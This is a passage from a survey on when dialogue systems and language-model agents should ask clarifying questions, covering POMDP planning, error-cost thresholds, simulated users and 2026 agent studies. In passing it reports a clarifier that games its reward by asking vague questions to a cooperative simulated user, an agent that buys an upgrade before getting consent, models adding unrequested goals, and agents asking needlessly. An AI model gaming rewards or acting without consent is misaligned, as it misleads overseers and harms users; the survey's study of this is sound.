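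Paek and Horvitz deal with part of this problem by letting utilities change during a conversation. They observe that asking someone to repeat themselves does little harm the first time, but by the second or third time the harm seems to grow faster than the number of requests, because people get frustrated. Williams and Young's fixed reward of −1 per question doesn't account for this. If the reward for the second question were −3 instead, the plan that checks any "delete" would be worth −0.45, and saving at once would again be better.

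POMDP planning works out the value of a question from what comes after it, as in the previous calculation. Any fixed plan has one average reward for callers who want to save and another for callers who want to delete, and its value at a given belief is the weighted average of the two. The plan that checks any "delete" is worth 2.8 for callers who want to save and −4.35 for callers who want to delete, so its value at the prior is 0.65 × 2.8 − 0.35 × 4.35 ≈ +0.30, as before. Each plan's value is therefore a straight line when plotted against p, and the best plan at any belief is the one whose line is highest there.

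The number of possible plans grows very quickly with more goals and more turns. Paek and Horvitz put the search space for a full look-ahead at the square of the number of states multiplied by the number of actions, compared with states times actions for the greedy method. For the three-city travel system, which has 1,944 states, that is nearly two thousand times as large. Williams and his colleagues made planning manageable there by finding good plans for 500 sample beliefs instead of all possible ones. Larger systems summarise the belief first. A system that covers thousands of cities might plan using only the probability of the likeliest city, with a single action, "confirm the likeliest city", instead of thousands of separate confirmations. This discards some useful detail, because a belief of 0.5 in Boston calls for a different question if the other half is all on Austin than if it is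 spread across the country.

Planning also produces thresholds without a designer setting them by hand. Suppose the voicemail system can ask one more question and will then act on the answer it hears. If the caller wants to save, the expected reward from acting on the answer is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 20 = 0. If the caller wants to delete, it is 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 10 = 0.5. After subtracting the 1-point penalty for asking, the question is worth 0.5p − 1, where p is the probability that the caller wants to delete. This is better than saving when p is above 0.39 and better than deleting when p is below 0.78, so the system should save below that range, delete above it and ask within it. The prior of 0.35 falls just below the range, which is why a single question wasn't worthwhile. With two questions available, the range widens enough to include it.

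A fixed threshold could match these numbers by luck, but would stop matching as soon as the recogniser improved or the penalties changed. The two actions would also need different thresholds, since the system can save at a belief of 0.61 but needs 0.78 to delete. Classification systems that share work with people use a similar pair of thresholds. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Murić and Minton, 2026) treats choosing them as an optimisation problem. The program accepts cases above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one, and sends the rest to a human reviewer.

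In the voicemail example, planning scores higher than saving at once, but only by 0.55, about half the penalty for asking a question. Both planning and the greedy method need an accurate current belief, but planning also needs accurate predictions of how people will answer and how the recogniser will mishear them. If those predictions are poor, the simpler greedy method may do better.

### A question can be informative and useless

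Both methods score a question by its effect on rewards. Another approach is to ask the question that reduces uncertainty the most. Information gain is how much the system expects the answer to lower the entropy of its belief, measured in bits. Value of information is how much the system expects the answer to raise the reward of the best available action. A question is worth asking if its value of information is greater than the penalty for asking it.

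Even in the voicemail example, questions with similar information gain can differ in how much they improve the decision. Asking "save or delete?" gains 0.18 bits at the start and 0.17 bits after one "delete". But if the system has to act straight after the answer, asking at the start raises the expected score by only 0.43 points, less than the penalty for asking. After one "delete", it raises the score by almost 4 points, because without asking again the system would delete the message on weak evidence.

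If the recogniser has returned "save", a second question still gains 0.11 bits, but its value is zero. The answer will move p to either 0.07 or 0.41. Both are below 0.625, so the system will save the message either way, and the question only wastes the caller's time.

The gap can be much larger. Suppose the caller is equally likely to be using any of four phones, and which one they use is unrelated to what they want done. Asking "Which phone are you calling from?" would remove two bits of uncertainty, eleven times as much as "save or delete?", but the answer wouldn't affect the decision.

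An assistant told to "delete the old drafts" can make the same mistake. Asking which of eight projects the drafts belong to could remove three bits of uncertainty, but the answer changes nothing if all the drafts will be deleted anyway. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that one of the drafts is the only copy of something. Asking about that can remove at most 0.29 bits, but it might prevent the one mistake the person can't undo.

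Information gain is practical to use because nobody has to specify how good or bad each outcome would be. It also tends to pick sensible questions when each possible intent calls for a different action and all mistakes are about equally bad. Those conditions roughly hold for a guessing game or a quiz, but much less so for an agent with access to someone's files. Some recent language-model systems, including BED-LLM, choose questions by information gain, while REVOIR uses value of information.

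In *Deciding Whether to Ask Clarifying Questions in Large-Scale Spoken Language Understanding*, Kim, Wang and colleagues worked on Amazon's Alexa, where a request can be ambiguous because of the speech recognition, the intent or the system's competing interpretations. Asking about every ambiguity would spoil the experience with too many questions, so they trained a neural network to ask only when the user's satisfaction depended on it.

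### Where the costs come from

Williams and Young chose rewards of +5, −10 and −20 for an illustration, though in a real system someone has to justify the numbers. Doubling every reward leaves every decision unchanged, but the ratios between the rewards matter a great deal.

Utilities can come from the people who will use the system. DeepListener came with a set of sliders for this purpose. For a prompt such as "Would you like to view the next email message?", the designer or user ranked the possible responses to each intention and marked how much better one was than another, and the program turned the settings into utilities. Paek and Horvitz contrast this prompt with "Would you like a clean install?", from a program that helps people reinstall an operating system. Opening the wrong email wastes a moment, but mishearing the answer about the clean install is serious and almost irreversible,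 so the system should need far more certainty before acting on a "yes". They list assessing utilities as one of the main challenges for their approach, and warn that the mathematically best action may not be the most natural one in a conversation.

Designers of conventional systems usually set the rejection threshold by custom. A commercial recogniser from Nuance had a default of 45 on a scale of 0 to 100, which its manual strongly recommended keeping. Other designers assumed that a misunderstanding was as bad as a false rejection, or twice as bad. Bohus and Rudnicky (2005), in *A principled approach for rejection threshold optimization in spoken dialog systems*, proposed estimating the costs of these errors from recorded conversations instead.

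Bohus gives the full results in his thesis. He had 46 people book conference rooms by voice with a system called RoomLine, producing 449 dialogues and 8,278 user turns. For each dialogue, he counted how many correct and incorrect pieces of information the system took in per turn, and recorded whether the person got the right room. He then fitted a logistic regression, a formula that predicts the odds of success from those counts. Its coefficients show how much the odds rise with each correct item and fall with each incorrect one.

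Bohus expected the harm from errors to vary over the conversation, so he divided RoomLine's 71 dialogue states into three groups according to what the system had just asked. For each group, he simulated different thresholds on the recorded data and found the one with the highest total value.

| After this kind of question | Value of a correct item | Cost of an incorrect item | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
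| Open ("How may I help you?") | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Yes or no | 3.39 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Other ("Starting at what time?") | 2.53 | 3.56 | 0.61 |

In two of the three groups, the best policy was never to reject anything. The system had been using a threshold of 0.3 everywhere, which was too high for open questions and too low for questions about times and sizes. Questions about times and sizes were the only group in which an incorrect item did more harm than a correct one did good. In that group, an extra 0.1 incorrect items per turn was associated with a drop of about 30% in the odds of success.

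For yes/no questions, the exact threshold hardly mattered. Most answers got high confidence scores, so any threshold from 0 to 0.6 gave about the same result. For open questions, the threshold of zero was partly a way to ignore bad confidence scores. Bohus had trained the scores on earlier calls, in which people were testing the system's limits and their long sentences usually led to misunderstandings. The new participants were trying to book rooms, and their long sentences were mostly sensible and correctly recognised, but the scores were still low. The system wrongly rejected 17.4% of utterances after open questions, compared with about 2% elsewhere.

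These estimates are rough. For both open and yes/no questions, the estimated harm from an incorrect item is smaller than its standard error, so the data are compatible with no harm or with much more. As a check, Bohus split the dialogues in half and fitted each half separately, and the best thresholds came out in the same places. But every conversation used a threshold of 0.3, and a simulation on old recordings can't show how people would have responded if the system had accepted more of their speech. The analysis also covers only accepting and rejecting, so it doesn't estimate the harm from asking for confirmation.

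Bohus's results are a good argument against using one threshold for everything, but they help less with actions that can do lasting damage. His method weights an error by how much it affects whether people complete their task, and a study participant who ends up with the wrong room loses nothing beyond the failed task. The method gives no weight to harms that the measure of success leaves out, and it can't estimate a weight for a harm that never occurs in the 449 dialogues.

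### Pricing an act that nobody can undo

In the voicemail example, the best plan in the table wrongly deletes 260 messages in every 10,000 calls, while saving every message deletes none. The plan scores better only because the penalty for a wrong deletion is 20. At a penalty of 41 the two would score equally, and above that the designer should prefer to save everything unless the system can ask more questions. Nobody can say from first principles whether losing a voicemail is 20 or 41 times as bad as answering one question, and it presumably depends on the message.

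The loss from a mistaken payment is already in money, so it can be compared directly with the cost of confirming. Suppose that answering a confirmation costs a person ten pence worth of time and always catches a mistake. An agent should then confirm whenever the chance of an error, multiplied by the loss, is more than ten pence. For a £20 payment, that means confirming if the chance of an error is above 0.5%. For a £2,000 payment, the threshold is 0.005%, or one in 20,000. No system described so far has probabilities accurate enough to tell a one-in-20,000 risk from a one-in-1,000 risk, so in practice the agent should always confirm the larger payment. It should also always confirm a message that would embarrass the sender if it went to the wrong person, since even the size of that loss is a guess.

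Designers can also make mistakes less harmful. If the voicemail system kept deleted messages for a week, a wrong deletion might score −10, the same as a wrong save. The belief at which deleting beats saving would then fall from 0.625 to 0.5. The value of asking one question and acting on the answer would rise from −0.83 to +0.48, more than the double-checking plan achieved when deletions were permanent. For an agent that handles files, moving the drafts to a recoverable folder may therefore help more than choosing a better question. A bank transfer that has cleared or an email that someone has read can't be reversed this way.

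### Rules that limit a learned policy

Companies that run telephone systems don't want a program to weigh certain requirements against convenience. A bank's system, for example, must verify a password before giving access to an account. In a standard POMDP, the planner can choose any action at any time. A designer can discourage the wrong actions with large penalties, but Williams points out in *Integrating expert knowledge into POMDP optimization for spoken dialog systems* that penalties express a preference rather than the constraint the company wants.

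His solution was to run a conventional system and a POMDP side by side. At each turn, hand-written rules list the allowed actions, each suited to that point in the conversation. The learned policy estimates the long-term reward of only those actions and picks the best. If the rules allow just one action, the system takes it.

Williams built this into a voice dialer at AT&T, which connected callers to any of 50,000 employees. On the first turn, the system could only ask for a name. After that, it could ask again or confirm the name. It could ask for a city only if several employees shared the most likely name, and could ask "office or mobile?" only if the person with that name had both. It could transfer the call only after trying to confirm the name.

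The rewards were +20 for a correct transfer, −20 for a wrong one and −1 for each thing the system said. A confirmation can at best turn a −20 into a +20, so it gains at most 40 times the probability that the name is wrong. Once the belief in a name is above 0.975, that gain is smaller than the 1 point lost by asking, and without the rule about transfers a policy would transfer the call immediately. The rule makes the system ask anyway, which protects the caller if the belief is too high.

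Williams compared three versions in simulation: the existing hand-written dialer, a POMDP that could take any action, and a combination of the two. He trained the two learned versions on between 10 and 10,000 simulated dialogues, repeating the process ten times for each amount. With enough training, both completed more calls than the hand-written dialer and performed about equally well. The combination needed far fewer training dialogues to reach that level, and its results varied less between runs, because it never had to learn that asking for the city of an unambiguous name is pointless. The comparison shows that the rules reduce performance little under the simulator's assumptions about callers, but it is weaker evidence about real callers because Williams trained and tested the policies on the same simulator. He also installed one of the combined policies on the laboratory's internal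 phone system, alongside the old dialer.

The same combination of rules and estimates suits an agent that deletes files, makes payments or sends messages. Hand-written rules can cover the few actions whose potential harm nobody can quantify, and an estimate of expected reward can decide the rest, such as whether to ask about the format of a summary or just pick one. But the dialer had only one action that could do harm, so one rule was enough. An agent with access to a computer can delete a file through a menu, a command or a script it has written itself, so a rule about "the delete action" may miss some of these methods. Whatever carries out the deletion has to enforce the rule, so that the agent can't bypass it.

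Williams's rule also requires only that the system ask for confirmation, and a person who has already approved thirty harmless actions may say yes to the next one without listening.

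## Experiments with simulated users

A voicemail system with two possible user goals is small enough to solve on paper, but a service with thousands of goals has to learn its policy from practice. Some of the standard methods needed around 100,000 conversations to find a good policy, and Young and colleagues point out that few people are willing to talk to a half-trained system. Recordings can't fully replace live callers, because they only show how people responded to what the old system said. Researchers therefore wrote programs to simulate callers, and much of the early evidence for statistical dialogue systems comes from these simulated conversations.

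### Building a simulated caller

Most simulated users communicate in dialogue acts instead of speech. These are the notation that a language understanding component would normally produce, such as inform(food=italian). At the start of each conversation, the simulated user draws a goal at random, such as getting the phone number of a cheap Italian restaurant in the centre of town. In one common design, it then turns the goal into an agenda, a stack of things it still has to say. Each turn it takes an item or two off the top. Designers can estimate from recorded calls how much a caller tends to say at once. If the system tries to confirm Chinese food, the simulated user puts a correction on top of the stack and says it next.

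A second program, the error model, then replaces "Italian" with something else with a chosen probability. It may also attach a confidence score and further wrong guesses to make an N-best list. The dialogue manager receives only the error model's output. When the conversation ends, the experimenter's program compares the outcome with the goal it drew at the start, so it can score thousands of calls without asking anyone whether they were satisfied. The experimenter can also test the same policy at any error rate, which is hard to arrange with real callers.

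### Learning a policy

Each dialogue's score is its total reward. A typical scheme, from *Optimisation for POMDP-based Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues, 2011), gives −1 for every turn before the last, then +20 if the dialogue succeeds or 0 if it fails. An eight-turn dialogue therefore scores 13 if it succeeds and −7 if it fails.

The learner has to find out which action leads to the highest total reward from each belief state, but there are infinitely many belief states and it will almost never see the same one twice. Systems therefore usually summarise the belief first, as in the earlier example of planning with only the most likely city. Williams and Young's *Scaling Up POMDPs for Dialog Management* introduced this method as the summary POMDP. The system still tracks its full belief, but uses only a few numbers to choose its actions. According to Young and colleagues,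 a typical system used between 5 and 25 of these numbers, usually picked by hand. They might include the probability of the most likely goal, the highest probability in each slot, and the number of matching database entries. Once the policy has chosen a general action, a simple rule fills in the most likely value.

The system can learn in this smaller space by averaging past results. The designers spread sample points over the summary space. At each turn, the system finds the point nearest its current summary and usually takes the action with the highest average reward there. Sometimes it picks an action at random instead, in case one it has rarely tried is better. After the call, it updates the average for each point and action it used with the reward earned from that turn onwards.

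Suppose the nearest point stands for "most likely destination at about 0.6, not yet confirmed". Confirming there has brought rewards of 13, 12 and −7 so far, an average of 6. Going ahead without confirming has brought 16, −4 and −5, an average of 2.3. The system will now usually confirm, though three calls for each action are far too few to be sure that confirming is better.

Young and colleagues report that 750 to 1,000 points were enough for a system with five summary numbers and ten actions. With ten actions at each point, 1,000 points require 10,000 separate averages, which helps explain the 100,000 training calls. Using more points would leave too few calls for each average, while using fewer would make the system group together situations that need different actions.

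Other methods don't use the grid. The policy gradient method that Gašić and colleagues describe gives every action a probability that depends on weighted features of the belief. It runs a batch of dialogues, then shifts the weights in the direction that raises the expected reward. It explores more sensibly because it tries promising actions more often than unpromising ones, but Young and colleagues estimate that it also needs about 100,000 dialogues.

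### The travel test of 2007

In 2007, Jason Williams and Steve Young tested a POMDP on a travel task with three cities. The model had 1,945 states, made up of the 1,944 combinations described earlier and one for a finished call. They varied the recogniser's error rate from 0 to 0.65 and compared the POMDP with a baseline that kept only one hypothesis about what the caller wanted. The two did equally well with no errors, but the POMDP's advantage grew as errors became more common.

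When the recogniser makes no errors, a system needs only one hypothesis. Since the systems tied in that condition, the POMDP's advantage in the others must have come from how it handled errors.

The simulated callers, however, came from the same model of users and errors that the planner used. The POMDP therefore had the exact probabilities that a caller would give each reply and that the recogniser would misrecognise it. Errors in different turns were independent, and every wrong result was equally likely.

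That last assumption makes errors easy to correct. At the highest error rate, the recogniser is wrong 65% of the time, but the errors are spread evenly over the 17 other things a caller might have said. Each wrong result therefore has a probability of 0.65/17, or about 0.038, while the right result has a probability of 0.35. The recogniser is nine times as likely to output "Boston" when the caller said "Boston" as when the caller said "Austin", and two such results favour Boston over Austin by 84 to 1.

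Now suppose that half of all errors go to a single soundalike, so that a caller's "Austin" is recognised as "Boston" with a probability of 0.325. One "Boston" result then favours Boston over Austin by only 1.08 to 1, and two by 1.16 to 1. The error rate is the same as before, but the results barely help the belief update distinguish the two cities. Real recognisers do make some mistakes more often than others, and they tend to repeat them with the same caller.

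Williams later described the systems in this early work as "toy" dialogue systems, which validated the benefits of the approach. The 2007 test shows that planning with probabilities helps when the probabilities are right, but not how much of the gain remains when they are wrong. One way to find out is to train a policy on one simulated user and test it on another, as Jost Schatzmann and colleagues at Cambridge did in 2005. They found that the choice of simulated user strongly affected what the system learned, and that a policy trained on a crude simulated user could score well with that user but badly with a more realistic one.

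### Tracking and learning, separated

The POMDP in the travel test introduced two changes at once, tracking probabilities and planning with them. Blaise Thomson and Steve Young separated these changes by comparing three dialogue managers for tourist information. The first was conventional, with a hand-written policy and a single interpretation of the conversation. The second tracked probabilities with BUDS but still followed a hand-written policy. The third combined BUDS with a policy learned from simulated dialogues.

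The difference between the first two managers measures the gain from tracking, and the difference between the last two measures the gain from policy learning. In simulation, tracking alone clearly beat the conventional manager, and the learned policy did best.

Each point on the graphs came from 5,000 simulated dialogues. At a success rate of around 90%, that gives a margin of error of less than one percentage point, so chance is unlikely to explain the results. But this precision applies only to conversations with that particular simulated user.

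The gain from tracking is also more trustworthy than the gain from learning the policy. Nobody had tuned the hand-written policy through thousands of conversations with the simulated user, so its improvement with BUDS is good evidence for tracking. The learned policy, like those for Williams's voice dialer, was trained on the same simulated user that was used to test it, so some of its lead may have come from adapting to that program's particular behaviour. A designer who could make only one of the two changes would have had better reason to choose tracking.

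### Language models that seldom ask

In 2026, several research groups ran similar experiments on language models. The user has a goal, the agent sees only part of it, and a program or another model scores the result. Three of the five studies below formalize this setup as a POMDP. The uncertainty comes from what the user left out or later changed, rather than from misheard words. Stronger models have appeared since, so the patterns are more informative than the exact scores.

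*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives the example of someone who tells a banking chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot instead takes the money from the current account immediately, which triggers overdraft fees.

The experiment used 500 planning problems in five standard domains, such as stacking blocks or running a satellite. The agent received instructions that left out some of the human's goals, along with the plan the human expected it to follow. It had to work out the missing goals from this plan and from the differences between the human's picture of the world and its own.

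None of the four models asked a question first when told to name the human's goals. The instructions called for an answer, so this is weak evidence about how the models behave in ordinary conversation. Their guesses were often incomplete. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, found 75% of the hidden goals in its strongest domain, but it got the whole hidden set right, with nothing added, in only 56% of problems. In the satellite domain that figure was 15%. Mistral-Small-24B added goals the human didn't have in 82% of its block-stacking answers, and an agent that acted on those would do things nobody had asked for. Results improved greatly in some domains when the models asked questions and a fifth model answered as the human.

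Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, gave agents the option to ask clarifying questions. An agent may report low confidence because the task is hard or because the request is vague, and only a vague request calls for a question. Matsnev therefore had the agent report two numbers at each step: its confidence in the next action, and its uncertainty about the request, from 0 (fully specified) to 1 (critical details missing). The agent had to ask a question whenever its uncertainty about the request was 0.5 or higher.

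The test used five models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-v3.2, on 100 tasks per method and benchmark. The tasks came from a simulated web shop and a simulated household. Matsnev removed details from half of them, so "put a mug on the desk" might become "put a mug somewhere". Both baselines used a single confidence number, and one also kept its past confidence reports in context.

Matsnev scored the decision to ask with F1, which combines precision (the share of the agent's requests that came on incomplete tasks) with recall (the share of incomplete tasks that led to a request). On the household tasks, the agent using two numbers averaged an F1 of 0.68, compared with 0.39 for the simpler baseline and 0.50 for the other. In the shop, it averaged 0.46, compared with 0.18 and 0.21.

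These are large improvements over weak baselines. Since half the tasks were incomplete, an agent that asked every time would have an F1 of 0.67, about the same as the new method's in the household and much higher than its F1 in the shop. F1 doesn't count the times an agent rightly stays silent, so accuracy is a fairer measure here. Always asking would be 50% accurate, while the new method averaged 68% in the household but only 49% in the shop.

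The averages don't show two opposite faults. In the shop, GPT-5.1 asked questions in only about one in ten of the incomplete tasks, and nearly three-quarters of its questions came in tasks that Matsnev had left complete, though some of those instructions may still have left a real choice open. In the household, DeepSeek asked questions in 93% of the incomplete tasks but also in nearly two-thirds of the complete ones. It finished 23% of its tasks, compared with 54% under the simpler baseline.

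Across all models and benchmarks, including three with no deliberate gaps, the success rate fell from 28.6% with the simpler baseline to 27.0%. Matsnev found agents that spent much of their reasoning debating whether the request was complete and gave little thought to the task.

### Too many questions, and the wrong ones

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a separate small model, the clarifier, to decide when to ask. It watches an agent handle shop orders or airline bookings. After each of the agent's actions, such as a database lookup, it either puts a question to the user or stays silent. In training, each question earns the reward

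R = (1/L) · [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)]

where G is a written statement of the user's true goal, L is its length in tokens, x is the conversation so far, and Q and A are the question and the answer. The reward is positive if the exchange makes the true goal more probable in the model's estimate, and silence earns zero. The researchers need to know the goal to calculate this, so it works only in training.

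The clarifier, a version of Qwen3-1.7B, was trained on 500 shop conversations and tested on 115 new shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. Before training, it asked 4.2 questions per task, and an agent based on Qwen3-8B had an average success rate of 14.9%, slightly below the 15.4% the agent achieved with no questions. After training, the clarifier asked 1.3 questions per task and the agent's success rate rose to 17.8%. With a larger untrained clarifier, which asked 2.7 questions per task, the agent's success rate was only 11.9%.

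The same agent succeeded only 18.0% of the time even when the first message it received stated the whole goal. Most of its failures therefore had little to do with missing information, and asking clarifying questions could not have prevented them.

The paper reports an average gain of 3.7 percentage points across five agents, from 23.6% to 27.3%, but its results for the individual agents average 27.0%, a gain of 3.4 points. That amounts to roughly two more shop tasks and three more airline tasks per agent. The gain is small, but all five agents improved, with only 0.3 extra steps per task.

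In another test, Deng and colleagues varied the cap on the number of questions. Success rose from about 15% to over 21% at moderate caps, then levelled off or fell at higher ones. They suggest that extra questions clutter the conversation and distract the agent. Unlike telephone callers, these simulated users could not become impatient with the extra questions.

A more worrying side effect of the reward is that it teaches the clarifier to avoid explicit confirmation. In one example, a customer wants to exchange a pair of trainers. Asking how the customer wishes to pay earns 0.65, because the answer supplies a gift card number. Asking whether the customer still wants to go ahead earns −0.05, because the answer only repeats information the clarifier already had. Avoiding confirmation is reasonable when the text is always accurate and the user never has second thoughts, but a real customer might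 notice, when asked to confirm, that the size is wrong.

The clarifier can also ask too late, since it acts only after the agent has done something. One user wanted a cabin upgrade for "up to $600", which could have been the limit for the upgrade alone or for the whole trip. The agent bought the upgrade before the clarifier asked which the user meant. The price turned out to be acceptable, but the agent had broken the airline's rule about getting consent first.

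Agents that research and write long reports have a different reason to ask early, since they may otherwise spend half an hour on the wrong report. In *IntentRL*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to question the user before such an agent starts work. They removed details from the requests in 50 research tasks, used those details as hidden intents, and derived further intents from the marking scheme for the finished reports. They then generated 2,347 turns of example dialogue from these intents and let the model practise on a simulated user.

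The model asked nine questions on each of 50 new tasks. Only about 36% of its questions matched a hidden intent, and together they uncovered only about 27% of the intents. (The paper appears to have swapped the definitions of these two measures, but its results for different numbers of questions fit this reading.) The best rival method scored 21% and 18%, and the clarification steps built into OpenAI's and Qwen's research products scored 11% or less on both measures.

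The reports still improved. These are the overall scores, out of 100, on the main benchmark:

| Research agent | No questions | The product's own questions | IntentRL's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 39.4 | 40.7 | 43.7 |
| OpenAI | 36.6 | 40.3 | 44.9 |
| Gemini | 39.4 | not tested | 45.3 |
| Tavily | 39.4 | not tested | 42.1 |

The advantage comes partly from the test's design, because some of the hidden intents came from the same marking scheme that produced these scores. The lead was much narrower on a second benchmark, which used profiles of real people instead. OpenAI's agent scored 6.10 for personalisation on that benchmark with IntentRL's questions and 5.99 with its own.

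Reports were best after nine questions and worse after twelve. A person with a quick request may well give up before the ninth, so the best number for real users could be much lower.

### When the goal changes

Many older systems assumed that a caller's goal stayed fixed. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, tested language models on goals that change. They built each conversation backwards from an ordinary benchmark problem, so that by the last turn the user wants exactly what the original problem asked for and the original answer key still applies. In the earlier turns the user reveals details gradually, revises some of them (New York becomes Brooklyn), and switches between related tasks (finding a restaurant, then booking a table). The main test had two changes of each kind, spread over up to seven turns.

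Nine models took part. These are the percentages of correct answers for three of them, first with the whole problem in one message and then with the moving goal:

| Task | GPT 5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 99.0 → 80.5 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 96.5 → 78.5 |
| Database queries | 80 → 71 | 75 → 72 | 76 → 53 |
| Web search | 65 → 57 | 51 → 40 | 36 → 15 |
| Software repair | 86 → 80 | 86 → 84 | 76 → 76 |

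Three other models scored zero on software repair. Tack and colleagues found that several agents, including GPT 5.1, had used up the 100 tool calls allowed per turn, mostly searching through files. A zero with that cause is weak evidence of whether the model understood the user.

Accuracy on the maths problems was lowest when the user switched tasks. GPT 5.5 scored 96% when the user only revealed details, 97% when they only revised them, and 87.5% when they only switched tasks. GPT 5.1 also had to state after each turn what the user currently wanted. It was right 98% of the time with two reveals and 96% with two revisions, but only 82% with two switches.

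Another test separated tracking the user's goal from acting on it, much as Thomson and Young had done. On database queries with task switches, GPT 5.5 scored 65%. When the researchers added a correct summary of the user's current intent to every turn, it scored 75%, still below its 80% on the original one-message problems. About two-thirds of the loss therefore came from losing track of the goal. The rest remained even with the correct summary, perhaps because older requests in the conversation interfered.

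### Who played the user

The results above depend on what happens when an agent asks something, and the five studies handled this very differently.

| Study | Who played the user | What happened when the agent asked |
|---|---|---|
| Sikes and Sreedharan | A language model that knew the true goals | It answered |
| Matsnev | Nobody | The program revealed the full goal |
| Deng and colleagues | A language model | It answered, but in training only if the question was specific |
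| Luo and colleagues | Rules and a language model | The model answered if the question passed the rules |
| Tack and colleagues | Mostly a script | The script moved on to its next line |

Three of the five studies used a language model to play the user. Sikes and Sreedharan did so because experimenting with a person would be too expensive. In Matsnev's experiments, any request brought a perfect answer, so the results show whether an agent asks at the right time but not whether it can ask a good question. Tack and colleagues used scripted users, which test whether a model can keep up but give it no chance to gain by asking.

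Deng and colleagues found that a cooperative simulated user can spoil training. In early runs, the benchmark's standard user responded to "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" by disclosing the next part of its goal. The clarifier soon learned to repeat such vague questions, which earned high rewards without requiring any understanding of the task. The researchers then wrote a stricter user that answered vague questions with "No, that's all." They trained the clarifier with the stricter user and tested it with the standard one. This was a modest version of the 2005 cross-test, since both users were language models following similar instructions.

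Luo and colleagues trained and tested their agent with the same kind of simulated user. It used a program that compares the meanings of sentences to measure how similar each question was to the hidden intents, and rejected questions that fell below a threshold. Training rewarded the agent for a closely related similarity score, so, as in the 2007 travel test, the agent trained on the same assumptions that were later used to evaluate it. It still learned something useful. Without penalties for repetitive and irrelevant questions, the model's score on recorded dialogues stayed the same, because scoring one question at a time can't detect repetition, but the share of its questions that matched a hidden intent fell from 36% to 13% in live simulation.

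*SimulatorArena*, by Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), compared simulated users with people, using 909 conversations in which people worked with language models on maths tutoring and document writing. When the simulated users had profiles of real people's backgrounds and writing styles, their ratings of assistants had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with human ratings. That correlation is high enough to sort strong assistants from weak ones, but it doesn't establish that a simulated user will answer a particular question as a person would.

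Naous, Laban and colleagues (2026) found in *Flipping the Dialogue* that better assistants make worse simulated users. Developers train assistants to give complete, orderly answers, whereas people often put only partial effort into their requests and refine them as they go. When the researchers replaced the usual simulated user with a model trained to write as users do, GPT-4o's success rate in maths and coding conversations fell from 74.6% to 57.4%.

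## Trials with recruited users and live callers

In *Training and Evaluation of the HIS POMDP Dialogue System in Noise*, Gašić, Keizer and colleagues (2008) recruited 36 British people to test the Hidden Information State (HIS) system, which groups possible goals into partitions. Each person imagined being a tourist in a fictional town called Jasonville and spoke to the system to complete tasks such as finding a cheap Chinese restaurant and its phone number. A task counted as complete if the person got a suitable venue and all the details, or if the system correctly said that none existed.

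The researchers mixed three levels of noise into the microphone signal and played it through the users' headphones, so that users knew how bad the conditions were. At the worst level, speech was only 3.3 decibels louder than the noise. The word error rate over the whole trial was 33%.

Each person did 12 tasks, three with each of four dialogue managers. Two of the managers tracked probabilities with HIS, one using a hand-written policy and the other a policy learned from simulated callers. The other two kept a single interpretation of the conversation, again with one hand-written and one learned policy. These two managers were a strong baseline because an earlier project had put considerable effort into them.

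Thomson and Young (2010) reported the same kind of trial for BUDS, which keeps separate probabilities for each slot. The trial also had 36 people, 108 dialogues per manager and the same noise levels.

| What the manager kept | Policy | Tasks completed | Callers who thought they had succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single interpretation | Hand-written | 65% | 78% |
| Single interpretation | Learned | 66% | 78% or 81% |
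| HIS probabilities | Hand-written | 64% | 71% |
| HIS probabilities | Learned | 79% | 83% |
| BUDS probabilities | Hand-written | 84% | 84% |
| BUDS probabilities | Learned | 75% | 88% |

Each completion figure has a standard error of four or five percentage points. The two papers report identical completion results for the single-interpretation managers, including the average scores, although they give different ratings for the learned baseline. Both comparisons therefore probably use the same 216 baseline dialogues. If those dialogues went unusually badly, both comparisons overstate the advantage of HIS and BUDS.

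The best version of each tracking system beat the baselines, but the source of the gain differed between the two trials. With HIS, performance improved only with the learned policy, which completed 85 of its 108 tasks, compared with 71 for the better baseline. That difference is about twice its standard error, so it is only just significant. With BUDS, tracking alone brought the large gain, and the learned policy completed ten fewer tasks than the hand-written one.

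The learned BUDS policy ranked first in simulation. Its weaker result with people could be chance, but the transcripts contain a likely cause. The policy sometimes recommended a venue before the caller had stated all the requirements. The simulated user always responded by supplying whatever was missing, so an early recommendation did little harm in training. People often accepted a venue that broke one of their requirements instead, and believed that the call had gone well. This would explain why the policy has the highest rating in the table but only the third-best completion rate.

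Neither trial could test the theory's main prediction, that tracking helps more as errors become more common. Each manager had only 36 dialogues at each noise level. Gašić and colleagues estimated that they would need at least ten times as much data, and the first trial had already taken about 30 person-days.

The recordings did show that simulation had overstated the benefit of the user model, the part of the belief update that predicts what someone with a given goal will say. In *Modelling User Behaviour in the HIS-POMDP Dialogue Manager*, Keizer, Gašić and colleagues found that the model greatly increased the success rate in simulation. On the HIS recordings, using it to re-rank the N-best lists raised the accuracy of the top guess only from 74.9% to 75.3%. Re-ranking can help only if the recogniser has put the right interpretation in the list, and the real lists held 1.4 interpretations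 on average. Even a perfect choice from every list would have been only 78.9% accurate. With simulated callers at a 30% error rate, a perfect choice would have raised accuracy from 76.6% to 91.5%.

In a later trial, reported in *Statistical Methods for Building Robust Spoken Dialogue Systems in an Automobile* (Tsiakoulis, Gasic and colleagues, 2012), a professional driver took 30 people around Cambridge while they asked a system about restaurants. Success was measured only by whether the passenger said the task had gone well. BUDS with a learned policy succeeded in 70.9% of its dialogues, compared with 65.0% for a hand-written system that kept a single interpretation. If the two were equally good, a gap that large would turn up by chance about one time in five. The researchers thought the results strongly suggested that BUDS coped better with recognition errors, but 399 dialogues were too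 few to establish it.

### Learning from paid callers

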